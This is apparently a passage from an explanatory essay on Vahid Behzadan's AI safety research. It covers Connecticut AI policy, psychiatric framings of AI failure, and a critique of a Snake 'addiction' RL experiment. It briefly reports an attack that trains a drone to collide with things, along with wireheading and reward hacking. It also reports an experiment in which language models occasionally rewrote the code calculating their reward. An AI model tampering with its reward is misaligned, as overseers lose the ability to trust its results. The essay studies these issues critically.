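Behzadan thinks autonomous weapons are probably inevitable. If he is right, protecting them from hijacking becomes urgent. His 2017 example, in which an attacker trains a drone to collide with things, would then apply to armed machines.

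Behzadan has also suggested that humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might reach an equilibrium through incentives and resources. Presumably each side would then gain more from keeping the arrangement than from breaking it. The survey's warning about rewards is a serious objection. An agent may learn to collect a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, and a highly capable one might take the resources people meant to offer in return for cooperation. The question is less remote than it was in 2018, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

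### Advising Connecticut

In December 2023, during his first year on Connecticut's AI working group, Behzadan discussed regulation in the University of New Haven's *Professor’s Artificial Intelligence Expertise Helps to Inform Connecticut State Policy*. He was particularly worried about malicious use of AI, but also that well-meant rules could be misinformed and fail to anticipate how the technology might develop. He recommended "a path of informed regulation" that promotes transparency and accountability and has a solid technical basis, and called for public education to dispel myths about AI.

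The group had 21 members, including computer scientists, policy experts and heads of state agencies, and produced a 255-page report, according to CT Mirror (2024). The bill that followed, SB 2, contained many but not all of the group's agreed recommendations, according to *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) by CBIA, the state's main business association. The state Senate passed it 24–12, but it stalled in the House. A second version in 2025 also drew on the group's recommendations, according to CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill*. It passed the Senate too, then failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto because he thought it could hamper innovation.

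In 2025, Behzadan said in Government Technology's *Connecticut Professors Fear Dependence, Cognitive Decline Over AI Use* that universities' early attempts to ban ChatGPT had backfired and that "AI is here to stay". He wanted universities to teach students to use it ethically.

Connecticut finally passed an AI law, SB 5, in 2026. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont (2026) credits its drafting to Lamont, the attorney general and Senator James Maroney in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*. Maroney had also championed both versions of SB 2. The working group's influence on SB 5 was therefore probably indirect.

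The law is strong on the transparency Behzadan asked for but weaker on technical checks. FPF's *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, explains that employers must tell applicants and workers when software substantially influences decisions about them, but don't have to audit it for bias. Chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user must disclose that they aren't human and have procedures for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The law protects employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but doesn't require those developers to publish safety plans. The governor's office says the law establishes a program for testing AI under lighter rules, but FPF points out it only orders a plan for one, due by January 2028.

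## Can AI failures be studied and treated as mental disorders?

The last of the survey's eight open challenges was to learn from parallels with psychology. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy drew on one such parallel in 2018 when they proposed studying AI failures through *psychopathology*, the scientific study of mental disorders, their causes and their treatment. Their paper is a research agenda with no experiments. A follow-up the same year tested the idea by simulating addiction in the game Snake. Agents scored worse when the game offered them a "drug", but the experiment doesn't establish that they were addicted, and the follow-up's mathematics doesn't match the experiment's settings.

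### Why psychiatry?

Engineers can prove that a simple machine is safe by working out which states it could reach and checking that none is dangerous. Behzadan and colleagues expect this to become infeasible as AI systems grow more complex, above all for AGI. Humans are also too complex for such proofs, so scientists study human misbehavior at many levels, from neuroscience to psychiatry and criminology. A psychiatrist can recognize and treat depression without knowing what every neuron is doing, and Behzadan and colleagues want a similar level of description for machines.

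Some AI failures resemble mental disorders. *Wireheading* is an agent's pursuit of reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose. The idea goes back to experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through electrodes, even at the expense of other rewards. An agent that neglects its real task in this way resembles an addict. Behzadan and colleagues also suggest that repeated extreme penalties during training could leave an agent with something like depression or post-traumatic stress.

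The complexity argument is a good reason to look for a higher-level description of AI behavior, but a weaker reason to use psychiatric categories. Psychiatrists developed those categories for people, whose brains are far more alike than a Pong agent and a chatbot are.

Psychiatrists often judge abnormality by "four Ds": deviance, distress, dysfunction and danger. Dysfunction and danger are the easiest to apply to machines. A self-driving car that stops braking for pedestrians fails at its job and endangers people, whatever its internal state. Judging deviance requires a norm for comparison, such as an unaltered copy of the system, and unusual behavior can also be an improvement. Distress requires feeling, and Behzadan and colleagues offer no evidence that any AI system feels anything.

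They don't need such evidence for their main purpose. In the psychiatric definition they adopt, distress is one of several possible signs of disorder, which also include disability and loss of autonomy. They also cite an argument about the "philosophical zombie", an imagined being that acts exactly like a person but may not be conscious. If a robot could act exactly like a person, it could also misbehave as disturbed people do. This answers the objection about feelings only for machines that behave very much like people.

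### Modeling, diagnosis and treatment

The agenda has three parts. The first is to build mathematical models of disorders in AI, and simulators that show how they arise.

The second is diagnosis, detecting abnormal behavior and then classifying it. For this, Behzadan and colleagues want a catalogue of disorders like the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. An investigator could observe the system, question it as a psychiatrist interviews a patient, or read its internal values. They compare reading these values to taking a brain scan.

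The third is treatment, for systems that are too useful to shut down or reset. "Correctional training" corresponds to behavioral therapy and gives the agent new experiences in a controlled setting. Altering the agent's reward signal from outside corresponds to medication. Suppose a car has had one bad crash and now brakes at every shadow. Correctional training would take it past many harmless shadows, and the altered reward would penalize needless stops. Deleting the crash from its memory is risky because the car might then fail to brake when it should. Behzadan and colleagues warn that removing harmful experiences can make behavior worse.

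RL engineers already retrain agents and adjust rewards, so the psychiatric framing adds something only if the diagnosis helps them choose the right remedy. Behzadan has continued to promote the approach, including as a guest on the Data Skeptic podcast episode *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety in AGI*.

### A surge that learning can't cancel

For the follow-up, Behzadan and his co-authors chose addiction, which already had a well-known RL model, published in 2004 by David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* starts from the theory that the brain chemical dopamine carries an error signal, the gap between the reward an animal expected and what it got. An unexpected sip of juice produces a burst of dopamine. Once the animal can predict the juice, the burst at delivery disappears and learning stops.

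Cocaine raises dopamine directly. Redish therefore supposed that the brain registers the drug as better than expected every time, however familiar it is. In simplified notation, his error signal is

δ = max{γ(R + V′) − V + D, D}

where V is the estimated value of the present state, V′ that of the next state, R the reward and D the drug's dopamine surge. After each dose, V rises by a fraction of δ.

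In one simulation, Redish set R to 1 and D to 0.025. If we ignore discounting and later rewards, V climbs to 1 and stops when there is no surge. If the surge were an extra reward, V would stop at 1.025. But under Redish's rule δ can never fall below 0.025, so V never stops rising. If V rises by a tenth of δ each time, 400 doses take it from 1 to 2, and the next 400 take it to 3. Redish doubted that values in a real brain grow forever, and he got similar behavior from a version in which they stay finite.

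Redish's theory is an alternative to "rational addiction", an economic theory in which users maximize their long-run satisfaction but give little weight to the distant benefits of quitting. In Redish's model, the drug makes users' estimate of their long-run satisfaction wrong.

Animal experiments have mostly contradicted his model. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone added later, because the food is no longer a surprise. This effect is called *blocking*. The model predicts that blocking should fail with drugs, because a drug is always a surprise. But Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, acknowledges that the first tests found normal blocking with drugs. In another experiment, rats received smaller doses of cocaine than they had come to expect. They didn't value the lever more, as the model predicted they would. The best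 support came from a nicotine study, in which blocking failed only in the rats that responded most strongly to the drug.

*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested the central prediction of Redish's model, that dopamine neurons should respond more and more strongly to drug cues in particular. The researchers recorded 21 neurons in rats that had learned to associate one sound with sugar water and another with an opioid. The neurons responded about equally to the two sounds, although the rats worked harder for the drug. Exposure to the opioid seemed to strengthen responses to cues in general. This is a serious problem for the model, though Redish built it mainly on assumptions about cocaine.

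Other researchers have revised the model or questioned its scope. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a loss of sensitivity to reward after long drug use, and allows for blocking. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioral addiction, objects that Redish's account implies drugs are uniquely addictive, when gambling seems to involve similar learning. Redish now treats the runaway error as one of several causes of addiction, along with rigid habits, false beliefs and steep discounting of future rewards. He calls addiction a symptom, not a disease, and argues that treatment should depend on the cause in each person.

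### The Snake experiment

In Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid to eat seeds, which make it longer. The game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) added a second item, the drug. A seed gives 20 points and adds one square of length. A drug gives k times as many points and adds u squares, so it can earn more points now but leave the snake less room to move later.

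The board was 8 by 8, the snake began 4 squares long, and the agents used Q-learning with a table and a discount factor of 0.9. There were three settings:

| Setting | k | u | Points per drug | (k − 1)/γ | k/u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Small reward | 1.5 | 4 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Large reward | 6 | 8 | 120 | 5.56 | 0.75 |

Behzadan and his co-authors repeated the training 20 times in each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran 100 tests of each. The baseline agents scored much higher and ate more seeds, hitting drugs only by accident. In both drug settings the agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

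Behzadan and his coauthors see a bias toward short-term reward. But the agents ate similar amounts whether a drug was worth 1.5 seeds or 6, which is odd if the drug's reward was driving them. An agent that headed for whichever item was closer would also eat about as many of each.

The baseline differs from the other settings in both reward and length, because its drugs give no points and don't lengthen the snake. In the large-reward setting, a single drug lengthens the snake from 4 squares to 12, which makes it much harder to steer. The lower scores could come from the added length alone. A control in which drugs lengthen the snake but give no points would have separated the two effects.

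### Checking the condition for addiction

Behzadan and his co-authors count an agent as addicted if it ranks the drug above the alternative even though the drug leads to a worse future. They assume that the alternative is a seed the agent could eat at once. With V(drug) and V(seed) for the value of what follows each choice, addiction requires

V(drug) < V(seed), but 20k + γV(drug) > 20 + γV(seed)

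The drug's extra points must therefore outweigh the loss of future value. That loss can't exceed the points from filling the whole board with seeds, which is 20(n² − L₀) for a board n squares wide and a snake that starts L₀ squares long. This gives a condition that would guarantee the second inequality:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here the right-hand side is 64 − 4 = 60, so k must exceed 55. The paper states that the large-reward setting meets the condition, but with k = 6 the left-hand side is only 5.6.

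A second condition, k/u < 1, makes the drug worse than seeds over a full game, because the drug earns fewer points per square. Filling the board with seeds would earn 1,200 points. In the large-reward setting, seven drugs would take up 56 of the 60 free squares and earn 840. To meet both conditions, u would also have to be greater than 55. A single drug would then add at least 56 squares to the snake, which would cover at least 60 of the board's 64.

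The first condition is so demanding partly because it ignores discounting. At γ = 0.9, even if a snake ate a seed on every move forever, its future rewards would be worth only 10 seeds, so any k above 10 would be enough. If a seed takes about five moves to reach, future rewards are worth about 1.6 seeds and k only has to exceed 2.4. Addiction as the paper defines it may therefore be possible at k = 6, but the published condition can't be used to show this, and none of the experiments tested it.

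### Addiction, or something simpler?

The Snake drug lacks the surge, D, that produces addiction in Redish's model. Its 120 points are a large but ordinary reward, R, which the agent can learn to predict until the prediction error falls to zero.

Discounting is a simpler explanation for any preference for the drug. The stated goal was the highest total score, with every point counting equally, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a seed 50 moves away counts for about half a percent of its points. An agent that takes 120 points now and ends up cramped later is acting as its discount factor dictates, which is closer to rational addiction than to Redish's theory. Raising γ would test this explanation.

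The agents may also have needed more training. Behzadan and his co-authors report that those in the drug settings had not reached optimal play and suggest that more exploration could help. For a weak player that usually crashes before the board fills up, a drug worth six seeds may even be the better choice.

Redish's 2021 review uses the definition of a disorder as a *harmful dysfunction*, meaning that something isn't working as it should and society judges the result harmful. By that standard the Snake agents had no disorder, because nothing in their learning had broken down. The same is true of many agents that exploit a badly written reward. The psychopathology paper uses a much broader definition that includes behavior that harms the agent, its environment or society, which would make nearly every serious AI failure a disorder.

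"Addicted" is also a poor explanation of what the agents did, because it doesn't distinguish a bad reward from steep discounting or unfinished training, which each need a different fix. The word also suggests craving and suffering, and there is no evidence of either here. Behzadan and colleagues defend the framing as a useful abstraction that makes complex systems easier to study and lets AI researchers borrow from an established science. That defense is weak for a small Snake program, which anyone can analyze directly, but stronger for large language models, whose inner workings are much harder to follow.

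### Looking for disorders in language models

Research on disorders *in* AI systems is separate from the debate about "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that appear or worsen in people who use chatbots heavily. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) object that the term groups different conditions together, some of which existed before the person used a chatbot.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, searched the internals of 12 open models for the structure of a mental disorder. They relied on the theory that symptoms sustain each other. For example, guilt can worsen low mood, which leads to hopelessness and more guilt. They identified internal features for 12 symptoms of depression and mania. They then strengthened one feature at a time while the model repeatedly answered 30 questions. Each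 answer could draw only on earlier answers to the other 29 questions. Strengthening one depressive feature activated others, and many of these stayed active after the researchers stopped intervening.

This goes well beyond giving a chatbot a questionnaire, but the model's gloomy answers were still in its context after the intervention ended, so it may have just continued in the same tone. Lee and colleagues reply that models with several active symptoms were harder to return to normal through conversation than models with one, which they think a preference for consistent text can't explain. They concede that they didn't rule out every alternative, and they don't claim that the models suffer.

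*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) offers something like the catalogue the 2018 agenda called for, with a standard report format and 20 cases. It groups cases by cause instead of symptom, because two models that make things up may do so for different reasons and need different remedies. The evidence is thin so far. Eight cases are self-reported or anecdotal and come from a single AI agent. In one, the agent received 76 ambiguous instructions in a month and never asked for clarification. Only one case rests on a controlled experiment, in which a model's cooperation rate fell from 95% to 20% after it received competitive instructions. The drop could be plain obedience, and the medical name adds little. Jeong says the medical terms are only analogies.

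The most demanding test comes from Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*. They set three criteria for claiming that a machine's state corresponds to a human disorder:

- **Cause:** the machine's history changed it, as a comparison with an identical copy without that history shows.
- **Alternatives:** nothing except a process shared with people explains the change.
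- **Correspondence:** the results fit one theory of the human disorder better than its rivals.

None of the 43 studies they examined met all three. For a language model, the main alternative explanation is that it is reproducing how disturbed people talk in its training text. None of the studies of models trained on text ruled this out. In one, chatbots were labeled "addicted" because they kept betting on a losing slot machine, but half of the prompts had hinted that the machine might have hidden patterns.

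Schulz and Scheuber also describe an experiment much closer to wireheading. Researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that let the models get the reward without doing the work. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. This behavior is worrying whether or not it resembles anything in a human mind.

The Snake experiment only partly meets the first criterion. Its agents all started from the same blank table, so the baseline agents are nearly identical copies. But the paper doesn't report testing all the agents on the same board, so the drug agents may have scored worse because their game was harder. The January 2017 Pong attack has the same ambiguity because nobody tested the agent on clean screens.

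Snake has one advantage over a chatbot on the second criterion, because its agents were never trained on text about addiction and so can't be imitating addicts. But discounting, unfinished training or longer snakes could still explain the agents' behavior. The experiment fails the third criterion because it leaves out Redish's surge and doesn't compare his theory with any rival.

A better version would be easy to run. One group of agents would get a large ordinary reward for the drug, and another would get a surge that learning can't cancel. The drug would have the same effect on length in both groups. The experimenters would then raise γ or make the drug harder to reach. If Redish's theory applies, the second group should keep seeking the drug under conditions that make the first group give up.
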